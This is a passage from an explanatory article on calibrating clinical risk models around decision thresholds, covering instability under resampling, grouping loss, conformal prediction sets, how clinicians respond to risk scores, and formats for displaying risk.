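Software that flags patients with an uncertain diagnosis will tend to pick out the woman with a 50% risk of cancer, whose diagnosis is hardest to guess but whose decision is easy. It will tend to miss the woman with an 11% risk because she probably does not have cancer, even though her decision could go either way.

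Disagreement among experts causes a different problem, because developers check calibration against expert diagnoses. Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, point out that specialists often disagree and that many datasets rely on a single expert's label. Suppose pathologists miss 10% of cancers and call 3% of benign tumours malignant. Among women with a true risk of 8%, they would record cancer in about 10% (0.08 × 0.9 + 0.92 × 0.03). A model calibrated to those records would put these women at the referral threshold, although their true risk is below it. Cabitza and colleagues recommend having several experts label each case and modelling their disagreement explicitly.

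### What a calibrated 10% offers one patient

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that acting when the calibrated estimate reaches the threshold has the highest expected value of any rule that uses only the model's estimate. A doctor with no other information should therefore follow this rule even for a patient at 10.1% when the threshold is 10%.

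Even if a model is calibrated, its estimate of a 10% risk for a particular patient may be unreliable. The same developer might have produced an estimate of 5% or 20% for her with a different sample of training patients. She may also differ from other patients with the same estimate in ways that the model ignores. And a model that looks calibrated overall may not be calibrated near 10%.

### Calibration near the threshold

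Suppose a hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients. The model gives 500 of them a cancer risk of 8%, but 16% of those 500 have cancer. All its other estimates are well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.004, which is lower than any ECE in the radiology study, even after correction. At a 10% referral threshold, however, the hospital would not refer any of the 500 patients, 80 of whom have cancer.

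The harm depends on how far the true frequency is from the threshold. If c is the true frequency among patients with a given estimate and t is the threshold, each wrong decision loses

|c − t| / (1 − t)

in net benefit. Here that is 0.06/0.90, or 0.067 per patient, which comes to 33 cancers' worth over 500 patients.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this calculation on hate-speech detection, using six language models and 14 datasets. The predicted loss closely matched the benefit of recalibrating by isotonic regression (squared correlation 0.88), while the ECE predicted that benefit very poorly. The task was not medical, but the formula applies to any yes-or-no decision with a fixed threshold.

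Cabitza and colleagues call on developers to check calibration around the thresholds that matter in practice. The simplest check is to count events among patients whose estimates fall in a band such as 8% to 12%. If a share r of the n patients in the band have the event, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). The table shows this margin for an event rate of 10%, assuming that 5% of all patients fall in the band.

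| Patients in the band | Expected events | Margin of error (percentage points) | Patients needed in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | ±5.9 | 2,000 |
| 400 | 40 | ±2.9 | 8,000 |
| 900 | 90 | ±2.0 | 18,000 |
| 3,600 | 360 | ±1.0 | 72,000 |

With 100 patients in the band, an observed frequency of 10% is compatible with a true frequency from about 4% to 16%. The ADNEX study's estimate for the 118 women just below the threshold was similarly imprecise. If patients in a band have a true risk of 12%, it takes about 1,000 of them to show that the risk is above 10%.

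An evaluator can include more patients by widening the band, but a wide band can hide errors, as wide bins do for the ECE. A smoothed calibration curve has the same trade-off. Even an imprecise curve can reveal the direction of an error. In their 2025 paper on uncertainty, Riley and colleagues show a curve for a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. Among women whose estimated risk was 20%, the 95% interval for the actual risk was about 25% to 45%. The model therefore probably underestimated the risk for these women, though the size of the error is unclear.

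This kind of check directly tests the risk estimates for borderline patients as a group. It does not identify which patients have been misjudged, and it does not by itself defer any of their cases.

### Refitting can move a patient across the threshold

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, measured how much a person's estimated risk depends on the training sample. They simulated a population in which half the people had the event and a single predictor determined risk. The data also included ten irrelevant variables. They then drew 1,000 random samples of a given size, fitted a model to each and applied all 1,000 models to the same 100,000 new people.

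With 100 people per sample, the estimates for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. A sample of 385 was enough to estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, and the calibration curves were fairly stable at that size, but estimates for individuals still varied widely. Even with samples of 5,000, the estimates for a person with a true risk of 50% varied by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

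Developers have only one sample, so Riley and Collins recommend resampling it:

1. Draw patients at random from the training data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Repeat every step of model building on the new sample, including the choice of settings and predictors.
3. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every original patient.
4. Do this at least 200 times and compare each patient's estimates with the original one.

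The classification instability index is the share of refitted models that put a patient on the other side of the threshold from the original model. If a woman's original estimate is 12% and 350 of 1,000 refitted models put her below a 10% threshold, her index is 35%. Patients very close to the threshold will always have a high index, however large the dataset. High indices for patients far from the threshold are more worrying, and Riley and Collins found them in small samples.

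They applied the method to GUSTO-I, a trial of 40,830 people with heart attacks, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. The table shows the average difference between the original and refitted estimates for models with the same seven predictors.

| Training patients (deaths) | Model | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | Logistic regression | 0.3 |
| 752 (53) | Logistic regression that shrinks weak predictors (LASSO) | 1.9 |
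| 752 (53) | Random forest with shallow trees | 1.9 |
| 752 (53) | Same forest, with 300 patients held back for recalibration | 4.5 |
| 752 (53) | Random forest with default settings | 4.7 |
| 300 (21) | Logistic regression | 3.0 |

With the default random forest, people whose original estimate was 10% got estimates from 0 to 50% when the model was refitted. For a doctor with a 10% treatment threshold, the decision to treat such a person would depend almost entirely on which sample was used to fit the model. Limiting the depth of the trees removed most of this instability.

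Holding back 300 patients for recalibration more than doubled the instability of the shallow forest. The forest had fewer patients to learn from, and the recalibration depended on only about 21 deaths. This is another reason to calibrate on out-of-fold predictions in a small dataset.

Refitting on resampled data shows only sampling variation. The ovarian cancer experiment by Barreñada and colleagues, described earlier, also varied other choices made in building the model. When only the random sample changed, the share of models that disagreed with the majority about a woman's referral fell from 6% with 400 patients to 1% with 10,000. When the other choices varied too, it fell only from 12% to 11%. A patient can therefore have very stable estimates under resampling and still get a different decision from another team's model.

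### Grouping loss

Instability concerns how estimates would change with other training data. Even a model trained on unlimited data may give the same estimate to patients whose risks differ, because it has ignored or misused some of the information about them. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 60% risk of cancer. Half of them might be certain to have cancer while the other half have a 20% risk.

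For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true risks among patients with the same estimate. A patient's true risk is the frequency of the event among people with identical recorded features. The expected Brier score is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and a part that no model could remove. *Beyond calibration* points out that a Brier score of 0.15 could therefore come from the best possible model or from a poor one.

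In the earlier example of 200 women with an estimated risk of 10%, the 100 younger women had a true risk of 4% and the 100 older women had a true risk of 16%. Each group's risk differs from the average by 6 percentage points, so the grouping loss is 0.06², or 0.0036. The calibration loss is zero, and the remaining 0.0864 of the women's expected Brier score of 0.09 is irreducible.

Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss because it treats all patients with the same estimate alike. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) describes this loss as an information gap and shows that a probability calculated from only part of the available data can be perfectly calibrated for that part.

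The gap matters most for patients near the threshold. If a group's calibrated estimate equals the threshold t, and GL is its grouping loss, the 2025 paper by Perez-Lebel and colleagues proves that the net benefit lost per patient lies between

GL / (1 − t) and √GL / (2(1 − t)).

For the 200 women at a 10% threshold, these limits are 0.004 and 0.033, and the actual loss equals the upper limit. Referring all of them finds 20 cancers with 180 needless referrals, for a total benefit of zero. Referring only the older women finds 16 cancers with 84 needless referrals, for a total benefit of 16 − 84/9, or 6.7 cancers. At a 30% threshold, the same spread of risks would cause no loss, because doctors would refer neither group.

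Evaluators cannot observe true risks, but they can detect some of the variation in risk among patients with similar estimates. They divide these patients into groups by their features and compare how often the event occurs in each group. If patients with estimates of 70% split into two halves with event rates of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss is at least 0.01. It may be larger because risks can also differ within each half. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux used an estimator of this kind and found grouping loss in neural networks for images and text, especially when the test data differed from the training data.

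In the hate-speech experiments, the estimated loss from grouping explained about half of the variation in the gain from retraining a model instead of just recalibrating it. The ECE, AUROC and Brier score each explained a tenth or less. A developer who has already corrected a model's calibration may therefore help borderline patients more by adding a useful predictor than by trying another calibrator.

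### Local and credible predictive values

*Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) proposes two measures to show beside a single prediction. The local predictive value (LPV) is the share of correct predictions among past patients with similar confidence scores. The credible predictive value (CPV) uses Bayesian statistics to combine that share with the model's overall predictive value, so that a few unusual cases do not dominate the result.

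Suppose a model estimates a woman's cancer risk at 8% and labels her "no cancer". Among 20 past patients with similar estimates, 17 had no cancer, so her LPV is 85%. If 96% of all the model's "no cancer" labels were correct, and the calculation gives this overall figure the weight of 50 patients, her CPV is (48 + 17)/70, or 93%.

An LPV of 85% implies a 15% risk, above the 10% threshold for referral, while a CPV of 93% implies a 7% risk, below it. Neither value is clearly right. Three cancers among 20 patients are compatible with a risk anywhere from about 5% to 36%. But the overall 96% may be too optimistic for someone near the threshold, because it comes mostly from patients with much lower estimated risks. With 200 neighbours and 30 cancers, the CPV would fall to 87%, much closer to the LPV.

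Cabitza tested the measures on medical imaging datasets and found that a gap between them identified cases where the local evidence was sparse or misleading. A gap could prompt a second look, but neither measure guarantees that the risk estimate is right for a particular patient.

Both measures also count correct labels, which can mislead when the threshold is far from 50%. If a model refers women with an estimated cancer risk of 12%, about 88% of them do not have cancer. The resulting LPV of 12% would make the label look unreliable, even though referral is the right decision at a 10% threshold. For low-threshold decisions, the frequency of the event among similar patients is more useful.

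Past patients can resemble a new patient in their scores or in their features. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Local calibration* that measuring the reliability of an individual prediction is generally impossible. *Multiclass Local Calibration With the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) compares each prediction with the class frequencies among patients or images with similar inputs. This can reveal grouping loss, which comparison by score cannot, but the result depends on how the evaluator defines similarity and whether there are enough similar patients.

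### Intervals around an estimate

Resampling also provides an interval for each patient. Riley and Collins use the middle 95% of the estimates from refitted models. They call this a stability interval rather than a confidence interval because no fitted model is true, so it makes little sense to claim that an interval contains the patient's true risk.

Riley and colleagues illustrate the effect of sample size with two models of death after a heart attack, one trained on all 40,830 GUSTO-I patients and the other on 500, of whom 35 died. They refitted each model 10,000 times. For one patient, the model trained on 500 patients estimated a 24% risk, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. CRASH, an online tool for predicting recovery from head injury, already displays intervals. For a 54-year-old with an estimated 59% risk of death or severe disability, it gives an interval of 47.7% to 69.3%.

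Some researchers defer patients whose interval includes the threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a model of emergency care after chemotherapy whose developers suggested getting more information about patients whose interval included 20%. Estimates for Black patients were more uncertain than those for other groups, so such a rule would probably defer them more often.

The share of patients deferred depends heavily on how wide the intervals are. If every patient's interval were as wide on the log-odds scale as the one in the CRASH example, it would include a 10% threshold for estimates between about 7% and 15%. If it were as wide as the one in the example from the 500-patient model, that range would be about 3% to 31%. With these wider intervals, the hypothetical clinic would defer 800 of its 1,000 patients, including everyone with an estimate of 4%.

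Computing an interval from the training data requires the developer to supply the refitted models or other details that most published tools omit. A validation study can instead use the confidence band of the calibration curve, which gives the same interval to everyone with the same risk estimate, regardless of their features.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes, such as "no cancer" or "cancer or no cancer". A set with both outcomes means the case is ambiguous. In their cough study, Kafentzis and Selisios suggest confirmatory testing for these patients.

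To aim for 90% coverage, the developer takes held-out patients and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The developer then sets the cutoff so that about 90% of these patients score at or below it. For a new patient, the prediction set includes every outcome whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

In the hypothetical clinic, a patient with a 15% risk estimate scores 0.15 if they don't have cancer and 0.85 if they do. The cutoff across all 1,000 patients is 0.60, so a set includes "cancer" only if the estimate is at least 40%. The table shows the results, along with a variant that calculates separate cutoffs for patients with and without cancer and aims for 85% coverage in each group.

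| Estimate | Patients (with cancer) | Set with 90% overall coverage | Set with 85% coverage for each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 (20) | No cancer | No cancer |
| 15% | 300 (45) | No cancer | Both |
| 40% | 200 (80) | Both | Cancer |

The overall version meets its coverage guarantee, because its sets contain the true outcome for 935 of the 1,000 patients. However, it would defer the 200 patients with a 40% risk, who should have a biopsy without delay, and clear the 300 with a 15% risk, who are also above the 10% threshold. Coverage among those 300 is only 85%. Across all 1,000 patients, the sets include "cancer" for only 80 of the 145 who have it.

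The variant happens to defer only the 300 patients at 15%. Its sets include "cancer" for 125 of the 145 people with cancer, and this guarantee is more useful to a clinic worried about missing cancers. But it labels the 200 patients at 40% simply "cancer", although most of them do not have it. Raising the target from 85% to 90% would give all 1,000 patients both outcomes, which would not be useful. The share deferred would rise more gradually with the target if the estimates were spread more evenly.

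Neither version uses the harms and benefits that determine the decision threshold. The guarantee also holds on average over patients, and *Beyond calibration* notes that a guarantee for each individual is impossible in general. The average guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new patients and the held-out patients are like random draws from one population. A change in prevalence or a move to another hospital can break that assumption. Kafentzis and Selisios averaged each person's coughs first so that the guarantee would apply to people rather than single recordings.

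Some conformal methods report a credibility score instead of a prediction set. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* tested such scores mainly by checking whether predictions with higher scores were more accurate. This test does not show that 80% of predictions with a credibility of 0.8 are correct.

| Method | What it provides | Does it hold for borderline patients? | Deferred in the clinic of 1,000 |
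|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration in a band | Event frequency with a margin of error | Yes, as a group | None |
| LPV and CPV | Share of similar predictions that were correct, with no guarantee | As a group, if there are enough neighbours | None, unless the clinic adds a rule |
| Interval includes the threshold | Variation due to the training sample | For each patient, but for that source of error only | 800 with the widest intervals above |
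| Conformal, 90% overall | True outcome in the set at least 90% of the time | No, only on average | 200, all at 40% |
| Conformal, 85% for each outcome | 85% coverage with cancer and 85% without | No, only on average for each outcome | 300, all at 15% |

### Deferring to another test

Deferral is useful only if doctors can get a better estimate than the current one. Suppose they could give the 200 women at 10% a further test that separated the 4% group from the 16% group. The test would do as much good as finding 6.7 cancers, or 0.033 per woman. Since a needless referral does one ninth as much harm as finding a cancer does good, the test is worthwhile if it does each woman less than about 30% of the harm of a needless referral.

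If all 200 women really had a 10% risk and the test could not separate them further, the test would be useless, even though every estimate is exactly at the threshold. An estimate close to the threshold therefore justifies deferral only if the doctor also has reason to think that the women's true risks differ and that the test can detect the differences.

Pauker and Kassirer's rule, described earlier, follows this reasoning. Doctors test patients whose risk lies between two thresholds, and the distance between the thresholds depends on the test's accuracy and harm. If the thresholds in the hypothetical clinic were 8% and 30%, doctors would test the 300 patients at 15%.

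A model can also abstain when it has seen too few similar patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest, as a start, requiring an effective sample size of at least 10 patients behind each prediction. This minimum is low. With 10 patients and a 10% risk, the margin of error would be nearly 19 percentage points, so a patient whose prediction meets it could still be on the wrong side of the threshold.

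When developers report how well a model performs on the patients it does not defer, they should also report the share of patients deferred and those patients' outcomes. Otherwise a model can look better by deferring difficult patients.

### Should an interval change the decision?

When the only choice is whether to refer a patient, decision theory gives a reason to ignore the interval around the risk estimate. The expected gain from referring is pB − (1 − p)H, as in the earlier derivation of the threshold. This is linear in p, so if p is uncertain, the average gain depends only on its mean. At a 10% threshold, a patient with a mean risk of 12% should be referred whether the interval is 11% to 13% or 3% to 30%.

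Waiting for certainty would raise the threshold without anyone deciding to raise it. With intervals as wide as those of the 500-patient model, a doctor who acted only when the whole interval was above 10% would in effect use a threshold of about 31%. That means accepting about two needless referrals per cancer instead of nine, and as a result many more patients with cancer would not be referred.

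Michael Kattan and others have argued against showing intervals to patients, partly because a risk of 30% already expresses uncertainty. Riley and colleagues recommend that models provide intervals, but not that doctors always show them to patients. They accept that the point estimate should guide the immediate decision, and they value the interval mainly for judging a model and deciding whether to seek more information. In their example, a man has an estimated 0.5% risk of prostate cancer, with an interval of 0.1% to 10%. He might reasonably forgo further tests if he is 85 and in poor health, but he might want another test if he is 40 and healthy.

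They also show that uncertainty can change the point estimate. For a man who would choose a biopsy at a risk of 5% or more, the fitted equation gave 5.1%, but the average over the refitted models was 4.7%. The average is the better estimate, and it favours no biopsy. The difference matters little, because if 4.7% is right, his loss from having the biopsy anyway would be 0.003/0.95, or about 0.3% of the benefit of finding a cancer.

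The two sides therefore disagree less about the decision than about whether the interval is worth displaying. A wide interval is a reason to consider another test, but doctors who cannot order one should act on the mean. A narrow interval is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because resampling leaves out variation due to the modelling method, data handling and source hospital.

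## Showing the probability to clinicians

A calibrated estimate of 12% helps a woman with an ovarian tumour only if her gynaecologist believes it, takes it to mean 12 in 100 and compares it with a suitable threshold. Researchers have mostly studied these steps with vignettes (written descriptions of invented patients) and rarely in clinics.

### Clinicians' own estimates

Clinicians already have their own estimate of the risk when they look at the screen, and it is often too high. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States. There were 492 doctors, many still in training, and the rest were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The practitioners estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative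 one. The table gives their median estimates and, in brackets, the range that an expert panel drew from published research.

| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
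| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Much of the error in practitioners' risk estimates was present before the test, but they also misread results. In one question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test flags the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so the risk after a positive result is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

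*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports the same tendency among 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who answered scenarios adapted from the American survey.

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* suggests that some practitioners raised their probability estimates to allow for the harm of missing a disease. A doctor who does this and then applies a 10% threshold counts that harm twice, because the threshold already includes it. A correct risk estimate will look too low to such a doctor.

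### What doctors do with a cancer risk score

*Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) tested how 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England responded to a risk score. For each of 20 vignettes of possible bowel cancer, the GPs estimated the risk and rated how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw an unnamed algorithm's estimate and could revise both answers.

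The GPs' first estimates were higher than the algorithm's in 70% of responses and lower in 23%. After seeing the algorithm's estimate, they changed their inclination to refer in 26% of responses but reversed the decision in only 3%, or 95 of 3,140. The English guideline threshold for urgent referral is a 3% risk. The share of decisions consistent with that threshold rose from 63% to 68%, counting "uncertain" as inconsistent. The published totals imply that 77 of the 95 reversals brought a decision into line with the threshold and 18 moved one out of line.

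GPs were much more willing to accept bad news than good. The odds of a change were almost three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. In responses where GPs became less inclined to refer, their average estimate had been 22.6% and the algorithm's was 3.5%. They lowered their average estimate only to 7.6%, more than twice the referral threshold. Around half the vignettes had a risk of 3% or less, yet GPs still leaned towards referral in 68% of responses.

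The experiment treated the algorithm's estimate as the truth, so it measured agreement with the algorithm, not benefit to patients. The researchers did not tell the GPs about the 3% threshold, and only four of the 94 GPs who wrote comments mentioned it. A GP who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether 3.5% is a reason to refer.

A second experiment suggests that knowing the probability would not settle every referral decision. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) asked 200 GPs to rate risk as negligible, low, medium or high before and after seeing the algorithm's percentage. After seeing it, GPs lowered their ratings more than twice as often as they raised them. But referral still depended on how much each GP valued the benefits to the patient and how much worse they considered a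 missed cancer than a needless referral. The algorithm did not significantly weaken either influence.

The GPs said they would refer a median of 33 patients without cancer to find one with it. That corresponds to a threshold of 1/34, or 2.9%, almost exactly the guideline's. However, 17% would accept 90 or more, a threshold of about 1% or lower. These answers did not predict whom the GPs had referred, so a clinical team that sets a threshold by asking its doctors should also check whom they refer.

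### Confident and misleading models

Few experiments have shown clinicians how certain an AI is. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice and found only two. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. Jackson and colleagues see this as a possible sign of automation bias, or relying too much on software, which the FDA's 2022 guidance also discusses. In the other, an explanation helped experts when the AI was uncertain, but did not help nonexperts. Two experiments are too few to establish whether showing calibrated confidence improves clinicians' decisions.

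There is better evidence that wrong advice does harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), asked clinicians to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary (2023), a standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3. Explaining the biased model's predictions did not undo the harm.

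Clinicians may not discover such errors through experience either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The physicians had no patient histories and were not told whether the AI had been validated, so doctors in a real clinic might do better. Even so, a hospital should not rely on its clinicians to notice a miscalibrated tool.

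### Why calibration alone may not be enough

Doctors usually combine a displayed estimate with their own judgement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions this way, even with a perfectly calibrated AI. By rational they mean that someone who acts at one level of AI confidence and personal confidence would also act if either were higher.

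Suppose a calibrated model gives 200 women with ovarian tumours an 8% risk and another 200 a 12% risk. Before seeing the estimate, a gynaecologist records low or high suspicion for each woman.

| Model's estimate | Low suspicion | High suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2 cancers in 100 women | 14 cancers in 100 women |
| 12% | 16 cancers in 100 women | 8 cancers in 100 women |

The model is right on average, with 16 cancers in the first 200 women and 24 in the second. The gynaecologist's suspicion is also informative, since 11% of the women who aroused high suspicion have cancer, compared with 9% of the others. At a 10% threshold, the best policy is to refer the groups with 14 and 16 cancers, which finds 30 cancers and causes 170 needless referrals. That threshold counts each needless referral as one-ninth of a cancer found, so the net gain is 30 − 170/9, or 11.1 cancers.

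No sensible doctor would arrive at this policy, because it means referring a highly suspicious case when the model's estimate is 8% but not when it is 12%. The best consistent policy is to refer everyone except the women with low suspicion and an 8% estimate, which gives a gain of 8.9, compared with 4.4 from following the model alone.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that multicalibration can remove the conflict if the subgroups are defined by the decision maker's own level of confidence. The software would ask for the gynaecologist's suspicion first and then display 2%, 14%, 16% or 8%. To build it, a developer would need data on past patients whose doctors recorded their suspicion before seeing any estimate.

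The invented numbers are extreme, and the experiments on this point used lay participants. In the 2023 paper's data from 471 Americans, people did better with AI help than on their own at four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. They beat the AI alone only at recognising cities, where their confidence conflicted least with the AI's. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that the lower conflict was the cause.

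Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, isolated the effect in a card game with 703 lay participants. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. The player then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers chose which cards to show so that players' impressions conflicted with the AI's probabilities to different degrees.

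Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those whose impressions fitted the AI better switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Multicalibrating the AI for the group with the most conflict improved that group's decisions by only about 2 points. The experiment supports the theory more strongly than it supports multicalibration as a remedy, and the effect may not be as large for doctors.

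### Percentages, frequencies, bands, intervals and ranks

*Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gray, Page and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 tools in clinical use or open to the public. Sixty-eight tools expressed uncertainty as a plain probability, which was the most common way. Six used natural frequencies, such as "10 out of 100", and four put a confidence interval around the probability. Fifty-one tools sorted patients into risk levels.

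| Format | How a 12% risk might appear | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 12% | What the event is and whom the figure describes, unless the display says so |
| Natural frequency | 12 of 100 women with these findings have cancer | Small differences, if the display rounds to whole people |
| Risk band | Medium risk (5% to 20%) | Whether the risk is above or below a 10% threshold |
| Interval | 7% to 20% | The single figure that should guide an immediate decision |
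| Rank | Cancer is the second most likely diagnosis | The size of the risk |

A percentage alone can be ambiguous. Gray and colleagues entered a patient's details into a tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, and got "30.9%" with the label "low risk". The figure could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects the patient for 31% of the time they are asleep.

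A natural frequency makes clear which group the risk refers to. Gray and colleagues worry that it makes doctors think of an average when they must decide for one patient, but every risk estimate is a frequency in a group, and a percentage only makes this less obvious. Rounding is a more practical problem. Risks of 2.6% and 3.4% fall on opposite sides of a 3% referral threshold but both round to "3 in 100", so a tool for rare events should show risk per 1,000.

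Risk bands lose the most relevant information when their cut-offs are unrelated to a clinical decision. Only 35 of the tools came with an explanation of their classification rule, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One classified any risk below 50% as low. In the hypothetical clinic, that rule would label all 1,000 patients "low risk", including the 200 with a 40% risk of cancer.

Moving the band's edge to the clinic's 10% threshold would fix this but would turn the probability back into a yes-or-no label. Patients at 9.9% and 10.1% would get different labels, while patients at 10.1% and 60% would get the same one. A patient who would want a biopsy at 5% could not tell whether "low risk" meant 1% or 9%. Showing the number beside the band preserves this information and gives doctors a sensible category to remember. The category matters because people store the gist of a risk alongside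 the figure, according to the psychological theory that Kostopoulou and colleagues used in 2025.

A wide interval, such as 5% to 95%, can show a doctor that an estimate is almost useless. But if the interval is shown without the point estimate, the doctor has to choose a figure from the range.

### Aletheia's ranked diagnoses

In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) chose a ranking because they did not trust their model's probabilities. Aletheia is a diagnostic assistant for health workers in sub-Saharan Africa that runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. A small language model lists possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. In a test on ten cases, the first diagnosis was correct in eight, and the correct diagnosis was in the top three in all ten. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.275.

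Walusimbi and colleagues reasoned that clinicians would read any number printed beside a diagnosis as a probability. The interface therefore lists diagnoses in order, each with a severity label and a bar whose length is proportional to the model's estimate. It first suggests follow-up questions, then tests, and proposes a likely diagnosis only after the health worker enters the test results.

The bars undermine this caution. A bar three times as long as the next suggests to a health worker that the first diagnosis is about three times as likely, which is the claim the developers did not trust.

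The evidence for the ranking is also weak. Eight correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from 49% to 94%, and the test cases came from the same templates as most of the training data. The ECE seems to come from the same ten cases, and it doesn't show that the probabilities are bad. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.23 on ten cases spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%.

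### Withholding the number or correcting it

Withholding the probability could keep clinicians from following a confident but wrong estimate, which Aletheia's developers do not yet have the patient outcomes to correct. But clinicians would then rely on their own estimates, which would often be several times too high if they resemble those in Morgan and colleagues' survey.

A health worker also cannot tell from a ranking when to act. Suppose the list puts malaria first and meningitis third. The list could be the same whether the risk of meningitis is 10% or 0.1%, but at 10% the health worker may need to deal with it before the malaria, while at 0.1% it could probably wait.

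In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), Kelly argues that health systems should demand evidence that a tool's probabilities match outcomes, overall and in subgroups, and that the tool should make its uncertainty visible. Rescaling can improve a model whose probabilities don't match outcomes.

Walusimbi and colleagues plan a study of at least 500 patients. If the first diagnosis is still right about 80% of the time, it would be wrong for roughly 100 of them. That is probably enough to fit a simple correction to the probability that the first diagnosis is right, but not to correct each of the 50 conditions separately, since each would have only ten patients on average. Until the study is done, leaving out both the numbers and the bars is reasonable for a tool that mainly prompts questions and tests.

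Withholding the probability is harder to defend when a decision depends on a threshold and the developer has enough outcomes to correct the estimate. The gynaecologist deciding on a referral needs to know that the risk is 12%, and the display could show the 10% threshold beside it. No one has tested whether this would have made the English GPs more willing to accept a low score.

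## Writing the safety requirement and judging whether it is met

A display that puts a 12% risk beside a 10% threshold helps only if someone has checked that about 12 in 100 patients given a 12% estimate have the predicted outcome. A clinic that wants this assurance needs a written requirement with limits that a tool can pass or fail. "Well calibrated" is too vague, since the heart valve system's developers used those words for an ECE of 0.151.

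The requirement has to name the decision, the range of thresholds and the patients. It also needs to set limits on calibration error overall, near the threshold and in subgroups, and to include a comparison with simpler policies and the tool the clinic already uses.

### Why one cut-off cannot serve every tool

A single threshold for all tools, such as a Brier score below 0.10 or an ECE below 0.05, would be simpler, but it would accept some dangerous tools and reject some good ones.

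In the hypothetical clinic, where 14.5% of patients have cancer, the perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.105 and would fail. In a clinic where 5% of patients have cancer, a model that gave everyone a 5% risk would score 0.0475 and pass, although it could not help a doctor choose between patients.

The ECE rule has similar faults. Model X, which gave a 7.5% risk to the 300 patients whose true risk was 15%, has an ECE of 0.3 × 0.075, or 0.0225. It would pass easily, yet using it with a 10% biopsy threshold would leave 45 people with cancer without a biopsy. In a test on only 30 patients, the size of the folds in the heart valve study, a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.13 and fail. The limits therefore have to be based on the clinical decision and the harm of getting it wrong.

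### A requirement for the 10% clinic

Suppose the clinic will tolerate a loss of about two cancers' worth of benefit for every 100 patients whose estimates are near the threshold. This is a value judgement, and another clinic might choose one or three.

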